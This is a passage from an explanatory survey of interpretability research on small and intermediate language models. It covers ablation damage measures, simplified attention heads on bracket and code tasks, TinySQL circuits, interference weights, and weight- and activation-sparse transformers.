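If an ablation raises the loss by 0.5 nats, the geometric mean probability of the right answer falls from nearly 100% to 61% in the addition model, and that of the next token falls from 4.4% to 2.6% in Pythia-70m. Both are multiplied by the same factor, $e^{-0.5}$, but the addition model goes from almost never being wrong to being unreliable, while Pythia-70m was already uncertain.

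Dividing the increase by the intact loss would make the comparison worse. It gives 16% for Pythia-70m and an enormous number for the addition model, whose intact loss is almost zero. A better measure divides by how much the model has learned:

$$D = \frac{L_{\text{ablated}} - L_{\text{intact}}}{L_{\text{baseline}} - L_{\text{intact}}}.$$

The baseline is the loss of a predictor that ignores the input and always predicts the overall frequency of each output. A value of 0 means that ablation does no damage, and 1 means that the ablated model does no better than the baseline. We don't need to know the data entropy, because it is the same in all three losses and cancels out.

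The table applies this to an increase of 0.5 nats. It includes Schiffman's four-token Markov chain, in which each token usually repeats.

| Task | Data entropy | Intact loss | Baseline loss | $D$ for an increase of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition modulo 113 | 0 | about 0 | 4.73 | 0.11 |
| Markov chain | 0.56 | 0.56 at best | 1.39 | 0.61 |
| Pythia-70m on the Pile | unknown | 3.13 | 10.8 | 0.07 |

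The Pythia baseline assumes that all of the model's roughly 50,000 tokens are equally common. Using their real frequencies would lower the baseline and raise $D$, so 0.07 is an underestimate.

$D$ can also exceed 1. McCann's ablation of the depth counter raised the loss by 23.00, while guessing evenly on all three of the bracket model's outputs would give a loss of at most about 6.6 nats. $D$ is therefore at least 3.5, and the ablated model must have been confidently wrong. Reporting accuracy alongside $D$ is useful because a few confident mistakes can dominate the loss.

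Averaging over every token can also hide the damage an ablation does. In Baherwani and colleagues' task with 16 input bits, the inputs are random and the outputs follow an exact rule. Since the model predicts both, its average loss can't fall below about 0.32 nats. An ablation that left the model guessing every output at random would raise the loss on those tokens by 0.69 nats, but the average over the whole sequence by only 0.35. In ordinary text, the tokens that depend on a particular circuit may be much rarer, so $D$ is better calculated on those tokens alone.

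### Separating randomness from language

The Markov chain has a known rule but an unpredictable output, so it can help separate the effect of randomness from the effect of language. With a 0.75 chance of a repeat, its data entropy per token is

$$-0.75 \ln 0.75 - 0.25 \ln 0.25 = 0.56 \text{ nats}.$$

Changing the probability of a repeat to 0.95 lowers this to 0.20 without changing the vocabulary or the architecture. If an interpretability result changes along with the probability, randomness alone can affect it. If the result stays the same but differs in Pythia-70m, this kind of randomness probably doesn't explain the difference.

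This chain is a poor test of attention, however, because the next token depends only on the current one, so a model can solve it without attending to anything earlier. Chains with a longer memory require attention to earlier tokens, but *Attention with Markov* (2024) found that transformers failed to learn these chains' probabilities unless a mask limited how far back they could attend.

Wen and colleagues' bracket task avoids this problem. Between the minimum and maximum depth, the next bracket opens with probability $q$ and closes with probability $1-q$. With two bracket types, the next bracket has 1.5 bits of entropy when $q = 0.5$ and 0.57 bits when $q = 0.1$. In both cases, the model must track which brackets are open. Training several seeds at each value of $q$ would show how data entropy affects attention entropy, sinks and ablation damage while the grammar stays the same.

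## Models between the two kinds

Pythia-70m differs from the addition and bracket models in size, depth, task, training data and predictability. Intermediate models let researchers change fewer of these at a time. Compiled and semi-synthetic models have known circuits, and the symbolic name-choosing model performs a language task without English. Other intermediate models are closer to language.

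| Models | What researchers compare | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Bracket models | familiar and new strings, in the same model | the inputs |
| Character-level code models | exact and loose predictions, in the same model | the kind of prediction |
| Text-to-SQL models | easy and hard queries, in the same model | the difficulty of the task |
| One-layer text model | a one-layer addition model of similar design | the training data |
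| Weight-sparse code models | dense models that predict code equally well | the number of connections |
| Activation-sparse story models | dense models of the same width | the number of active neurons |

Few of these comparisons are perfectly clean, but each changes much less than replacing the addition model with Pythia-70m.

### Simplified heads on new strings

Most explanations simplify the model. A researcher might plot a head's activations along two or three directions and describe the head by the pattern they form. This works only if the other directions don't matter. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) tested this by putting simplified heads back into the model and running it on familiar and new inputs.

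They trained two-layer transformers on a Dyck language with 20 bracket types and a maximum depth of 10. Each layer had one head, and the width was 32. They then tested the models on three kinds of string:

- Familiar structures have the same order of opening and closing brackets as a training string, but different types. For example, "([])" and "[{}]" share a structure.
- New structures have an order that never appeared in training.
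- Deeper strings go beyond the training limit of 10.

The models were perfect on familiar structures, nearly perfect on new ones and about 75% accurate on deeper strings. They also learned something close to a textbook algorithm, unlike most of the bracket models Wen and colleagues trained. The first head helps compute the depth, and the second attends to the most recent unclosed bracket.

The researchers simplified the second head in three ways. The first was to keep only a few dimensions. If $q_i$ is a query, $k_j$ is a key, and the columns of $V_r$ are the $r$ strongest directions among the queries and keys on 1,000 training strings, the simplified attention score is

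$$(V_r^\top q_i)^\top (V_r^\top k_j).$$

The second replaced each query and key with the centre of its nearest cluster. The third, one-hot attention, gave all the attention to the highest-scoring bracket.

A simplified model with four dimensions reproduced nearly all of the original model's predictions on familiar structures. On new structures, it often disagreed with the original, which was still almost always right. A researcher who had compared the two models only on familiar structures would have wrongly expected the original to fail on new ones.

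The simplified head mainly lost the ability to distinguish one odd depth from another, or one even depth from another. After "([{}]", the next closing bracket must match "(", at depth 1. A head that can distinguish only odd from even depths might choose "{", at depth 3. The simplified heads made these mistakes even on new structures similar in length to the familiar strings, which had at most 30 tokens.

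One-hot attention had the opposite problem. It closely matched the original on new structures but was slightly more accurate on deeper strings. On those strings, the original head could attend most to the right bracket but still attend enough to others to make the prediction wrong. One-hot attention removed the attention to other brackets, so it made the model appear to generalise better than it did.

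Choosing the directions from a wider range of strings might reduce the gap. But Friedman and colleagues point out that a feature can matter for generalisation even if it accounts for little of the variation, and a method that keeps only the strongest directions will drop it.

### Exact and loose predictions in code

Friedman and colleagues then trained four-layer models to predict the next character in Java functions. Code contains some exact patterns, such as matching brackets, and some loose ones, such as the choice of a new variable name. The team simplified one attention head at a time and measured how often the prediction stayed the same, counting only characters that the original model predicted correctly.

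Simplified heads matched the original more often on Java than on JavaScript, PHP and Go, which the models had not seen. Deeper nesting in Java functions made no clear difference, perhaps because the surrounding code often indicates which bracket comes next.

The clearest failure was in a head that resembles an induction head. When the researchers reduced it from 64 dimensions to 16, the model kept 75% of its correct predictions for words that had appeared earlier in a Java function, and as little as 61% in unfamiliar languages. Even 75% is poor compared with the bracket models, where four of 32 dimensions were nearly enough on familiar strings. A copying head probably needs more dimensions because it has to match many different names, while a bracket-matching head has to distinguish only about ten depths.

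The gap between familiar and unfamiliar languages was larger for closing brackets and repeated words than for spaces and Java keywords. Friedman and colleagues suggest that predicting brackets and repeated words depends on attending to exactly the right place. If a copying head attends to the wrong variable, the model copies the wrong letter. The model can predict a space from several nearby clues, so a small error in one head matters less.

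The same models made all of these predictions, so size, architecture and training can't explain the difference. But simplifying one head at a time makes predictions that several heads support look easier to approximate. Simplifying all the heads together would show whether spaces and keywords are really easier to approximate or are just supported by more heads.

An exact rule therefore makes a behaviour easier to describe but can make an approximate description less reliable. For both kinds of model, the remedy is to test the explanation on inputs that were not used to produce it.

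### Database queries of graded difficulty

*TinySQL* (Harrasse, Quirke and colleagues, 2025) introduces a set of tasks in which a model turns an English request into a query in SQL, a language for requesting information from databases. Given "Show me the salary from employees", the model should write "SELECT salary FROM employees". The input resembles ordinary language, but each request has only one correct output.

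The queries have five levels of difficulty: selecting columns, sorting, counting and grouping, filtering, and combining tables. The wording ranges from fixed templates to synonyms to natural phrasing, but only the easiest level has natural phrasing. Researchers can therefore vary difficulty and wording separately.

Harrasse and colleagues fine-tuned three language models, with 33 million, 500 million and 1 billion parameters. The smallest had two layers and had been trained on TinyStories, a collection of short stories for children written by GPT-4.

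In tests on the templates, the smallest model used a shortcut, taking table names from the description of the database and column names from the request. The names in the request exactly matched those in the description, so the model never had to learn that "earnings" referred to a column called "salary". The researchers therefore used the versions with synonyms for their main analysis.

They used edge attribution patching to search for circuits, kept the attention heads on the most important edges and ablated the rest. The table shows the results for the smallest model after training on the third level.

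| Queries | Heads kept, out of 32 | Accuracy recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Selecting columns | 19 | 97.6% |
| With sorting | 16 | 74.6% |
| With counting and grouping | 18 | 78.3% |

The circuits for harder queries were no larger, but they reproduced less of the model's accuracy. The comparison is approximate, because an edge had to appear in every batch of prompts for the first two levels but in only 80% of batches for the third. Each circuit kept at least half of the model's heads, so none is compact.

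The method worked less well on the larger models. The top edges often involved MLPs, so the search selected few heads. Keeping only those heads recovered 5–10% of accuracy. When the researchers kept whole layers instead, they needed 14 of the 24 layers in the 500-million-parameter model to recover 71.6%.

This doesn't necessarily mean that larger models have messier circuits, because the researchers selected ten edges per batch in every model, which is a much smaller share of a large model's edges. The three models also come from different families. Selecting the same fraction of edges in models from one family would be a fairer test of size.

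A second search, based on SAE latents, gave a different circuit for the smallest model trained on the easiest queries. This circuit kept nine heads and all the MLP neurons in the first layer but nothing in the second, and recovered 80.6% of accuracy. The circuit from attribution patching had eight first-layer heads and six second-layer heads, and recovered 85.4%. The two circuits shared seven first-layer heads, so the methods gave fairly similar results for the first layer but different results on whether the second was needed.

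### How superposition works

A small model trained on one task may have enough dimensions to give each feature its own direction. A language model has many more features to represent, so their directions have to overlap, which is called superposition.

Suppose a model stores three features in two dimensions, using directions 120° apart:

$$d_1 = (1, 0), \quad d_2 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2}, \tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right), \quad d_3 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2}, -\tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right).$$

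If only the first feature is active, the activation is $d_1$. Reading along the three directions gives 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and a ReLU sets the negative values to zero, leaving the correct values of 1, 0 and 0. If the second and third features are both active, the activation is $d_2 + d_3 = (-1, 0)$. The reading for each is then 0.5 instead of 1, because the two features interfere. Superposition therefore works best when few features are active at once.

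Connections between features can interfere too. Let $e_s$ be the embedding of token $s$ and $u_t$ the unembedding vector of token $t$. In a model without LayerNorm, the direct effect of seeing $s$ on the logit of $t$ is

$$w_{s \to t} = u_t^\top e_s.$$

The weight connecting a pair of tokens is called a virtual weight because the model never stores it as a separate number. With 4,096 tokens and a width of 256, there are about 16.8 million virtual weights, but the two matrices that produce them contain only 2.1 million numbers. The model therefore can't set every virtual weight independently, and making one connection useful may make another worse. The connections this makes useless or harmful are called interference weights.

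### Interference in a one-layer text model

Researchers at Anthropic studied interference weights in a toy model trained to imitate a larger, sparse one. They knew the intended circuit, so they could check which connections belonged to it. They found that a weight's effect on the loss was a good indicator of whether it did. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) later applied the same measure to a one-layer transformer trained on English text and code.

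This model is built much like Nanda and colleagues' addition model, with one layer, four heads and no LayerNorm. The text model is twice as wide and has a much larger vocabulary, but the two differ much more in what they learned.

Turner and colleagues replaced the MLP with a transcoder, a network similar to an SAE that predicts the MLP's output from its input. They then calculated the virtual weights between tokens, positions, transcoder features and outputs. This expanded a model with 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million virtual weights.

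The helpfulness of a weight is the average increase in loss when it is removed,

$$\text{helpfulness}(w) = \mathbb{E}\big[L_{\text{without } w} - L_{\text{with } w}\big],$$

so a harmful weight has a negative value. One example came from the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", where the model has to predict "E" after "IN". The largest direct virtual weight from "IN" pointed to "utions", a token that never followed "IN" in the training data. That weight could only make predictions worse.

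Helpfulness is expensive to calculate, so the researchers also estimated each weight's effectiveness, or how much it changes the output probabilities:

$$\text{effectiveness}(w) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Var}_p(a)\big].$$

Here $a$ lists what the weight adds to each logit, and the variance uses the model's output probabilities $p$. If a weight adds 1 to the logit of a token, its effectiveness on that input is 0.125 when the token's probability is 50%, but only about 0.0005 when the probability is 0.1%. This explains how the weight from "IN" to "utions" could be large but have little effect.

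Sorting by effectiveness put "T" and "E", both sensible continuations, at the top of the list for "IN". In a sample of 1,111 weights, the most effective ones were all helpful, but helpful and harmful weights were mixed further down. Large virtual weights can still be useful, as the largest ones were for a feature that responds to Chinese text.

Removing the least effective 70% of virtual weights raised the loss by only about 0.01 nats. Removing 85% raised it by 0.07 nats but still left about 50 million of the 331 million weights. In a separate random sample, 47.6% of weights were helpful on average. The measure therefore transferred from the toy model to a trained one, but it didn't produce a small circuit.

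Nanda and colleagues, by contrast, could describe the output stage of their addition model with ten directions. The two models' similar designs suggest that having only one layer isn't what made the addition model easy to explain. But the comparison depends on how researchers divide each model into features. The addition analysis used waves suited to the task, and Turner and colleagues suspect that a better set of features would make their model simpler to describe too.

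### Models with few connections

Researchers can also try to reduce superposition during training. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained models at OpenAI on Python code while forcing most weights to be zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in every matrix and set the others to zero. They gradually lowered the number of weights they kept, usually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

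They then gave the models 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as closing a string with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that reached a target loss when every activation outside it was replaced with its average. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model that predicted code equally well.

The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections between 12 nodes, which are individual neurons and channels, much smaller than heads. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark and another identifies its type. A later head attends to the mark and copies its type to the end of the string.

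Dense models need much larger circuits than sparse models with the same loss for the same tasks, so part of a circuit's size comes from how dense models arrange their computations. But the models differed in more than the number of connections, because the sparse models also had restricted activations and a separate table of common token pairs, and they needed far more neurons to match the dense model's loss.

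Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability. At a fixed total size, making the weights sparser gave smaller circuits but worse predictions, while widening the model without adding nonzero weights improved both. Gao and colleagues have not yet scaled the models beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping them interpretable.

Another of their circuits closes nested lists in Python and resembles the depth counter in McCann's bracket model. One head averages a signal for opening brackets over all the tokens so far, and a later head checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a nested list. McCann's model multiplies its average by the number of tokens to recover the depth. The Python circuit has no such step, so its signal weakens as the list gets longer. Two opening brackets average 0.2 over ten tokens but only 0.05 over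 40.

This explanation predicts that the model will fail to close long nested lists correctly. Gao and colleagues confirmed the failure in the complete sparse model and found it in dense models of similar ability. This is good evidence that the sparse circuit reveals something about ordinary models, although other mechanisms could fail on long lists too.

They also trained sparse models together with a dense one, using "bridges" to translate activations between them. Changing a sparse model's activations for the type of quotation mark, then translating that change to the dense model, made the dense model much more likely to choose the other mark. The effect was weaker in a second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon.

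The small circuits may still be incomplete. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that replacing activations with averages is a weaker test than replacing them with values from other inputs, and that their circuits don't fully pass stricter tests. Turner and colleagues cite a replication by Drori that found small, readable circuits could misrepresent what the model was doing.

### Models with few active neurons

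Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, limited the number of active neurons instead of the number of weights. They trained five-layer models on TinyStories. In their main model, each MLP has 8,192 neurons, but only the eight with the largest activations can fire on any token. They wanted to provide a language model whose basic units are already known, so that researchers can test interpretability methods against those units.

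The researchers trained 35 models with different MLP widths and numbers of active neurons, all with the same seed and data order, so they could change the number of active neurons while keeping nearly everything else fixed. To measure how interpretable the neurons were, they had GPT-4o-mini explain each one and predict when it would fire, much as Heap and colleagues did for SAE latents.

| Model | Prediction accuracy |
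|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50.0% |
| Dense, same loss | 60.5% |
| Dense, same width | 66.7% |
| Eight active neurons | 86.6% |

The comparison at equal width shows that most of the improvement came from sparsity, not from having more neurons. The researchers estimate that, in these small models, reducing the number of active neurons from 64 to eight requires an MLP only about 2.3 times as wide to keep the same loss.

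Given "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the main model predicts "eat" with a probability of 98%. A circuit of 11 neurons kept 95% of that probability. On 15 other prompts, the median circuit had 12 neurons. The model has 40,960 MLP neurons, but only eight per layer are active on each token, so a ten-token prompt involves about 400 neuron activations. Each circuit explains only one prompt and leaves out the attention heads, so its size isn't comparable with that of a circuit for a whole task.

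The known neurons allow a direct test of SAEs, because each neuron writes along a fixed direction. Korznikov and colleagues measured how well different methods recovered these directions in one layer. The average cosine similarity between a true direction and its best match was 0.465 for an SAE and 0.709 for a transcoder. Random directions would give at most about 0.27, by the estimate used for the decoder directions in McCann's study.

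The SAE had favourable conditions, because its dictionary had the right number of directions and the right number active at once. Its reconstruction error was low, at about 4%. But as with the artificial activations in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, good reconstruction did not mean it had found the true directions. For Pythia-70m, nobody has a list of true directions to check against, so good reconstruction is even less informative.

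The researchers also produced superposition under controlled conditions. They trained a dense MLP with 1,024 neurons to imitate the sparse one with 8,192. Each dense neuron drew 80% of its activity from roughly 150 sparse neurons. One dense neuron combined body parts, verbs after "they" and expressions of time. Compression alone can therefore create neurons with several unrelated meanings. This doesn't prove that neurons in ordinary language models arise in the same way, because the dense MLP learned to copy another network rather than predict text.

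### Toy models or narrow tests of real ones

Researchers disagree about how much they can learn about language models from toy models. Korznikov and colleagues argue that models trained on artificial tasks don't process natural language, so it is unclear whether findings from these models apply to real ones. Harrasse and colleagues add that relying on toy tasks makes it hard to validate and compare methods. Researchers may never test an elegant explanation of a toy model on a language model, where it could turn out to be wrong or incomplete.

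The usual alternative is to study a language model on a narrow set of prompts, such as the John-and-Mary sentences. But components that seem to have one function on those prompts may have others on different text, like the heads that Li and Subramani found in all six of their task circuits. Superposition makes this problem worse, because overlapping features may appear only in a wider range of text.

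This is a reason to train a small model on the narrow task instead. Researchers can then study it on everything it was trained to do, so no unrelated task can go unnoticed in the same components. Critics can reply that this avoids superposition without explaining it, and that the small model may solve the task differently from a language model. Supporters can answer that these limitations are at least easy to see, while a narrow study of a language model can mislead researchers without any sign that it has.

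Wen and colleagues showed that looking at single heads or weight matrices can be misleading even in toy bracket models, and Friedman and colleagues found explanations of toy models that failed on new strings. But both groups could show what had gone wrong because they knew the rules of the language and could generate any string they needed.

The weight-sparse models suggest how much a narrow study leaves out. The quotation-mark circuit uses only nine of the 41 connections between its four main components and the rest of the model. When Gao and colleagues checked the circuit's nodes on the full range of training data, only some kept a single clear meaning. The model was designed to keep tasks separate, so we should expect more overlap in Pythia-70m.

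How far a result from a toy model should transfer also depends on what models have in common. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, distinguishes weak universality, in which models learn similar algorithms but may represent them differently, from strong universality, in which their internal representations also converge. Barez and colleagues find support for the weak form in attention patterns, features and circuits that recur across models. They consider the strong form less well supported, partly because measures of similarity between representations have proved fragile. They warn that if only the weak form holds, even a complete explanation of one model may not apply to another.

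Explanations from toy and intermediate models are most useful when they predict something researchers can test in other models. The Python circuit suggests a simple test of Pythia-70m, whose training data included code. Researchers could first check that the model closes short nested lists correctly, then make the lists longer without changing their depth. If accuracy stayed the same, Pythia-70m probably wouldn't be relying on a simple average. If accuracy fell, they could look for a head that averages opening brackets and test whether strengthening its output restores the right answer.
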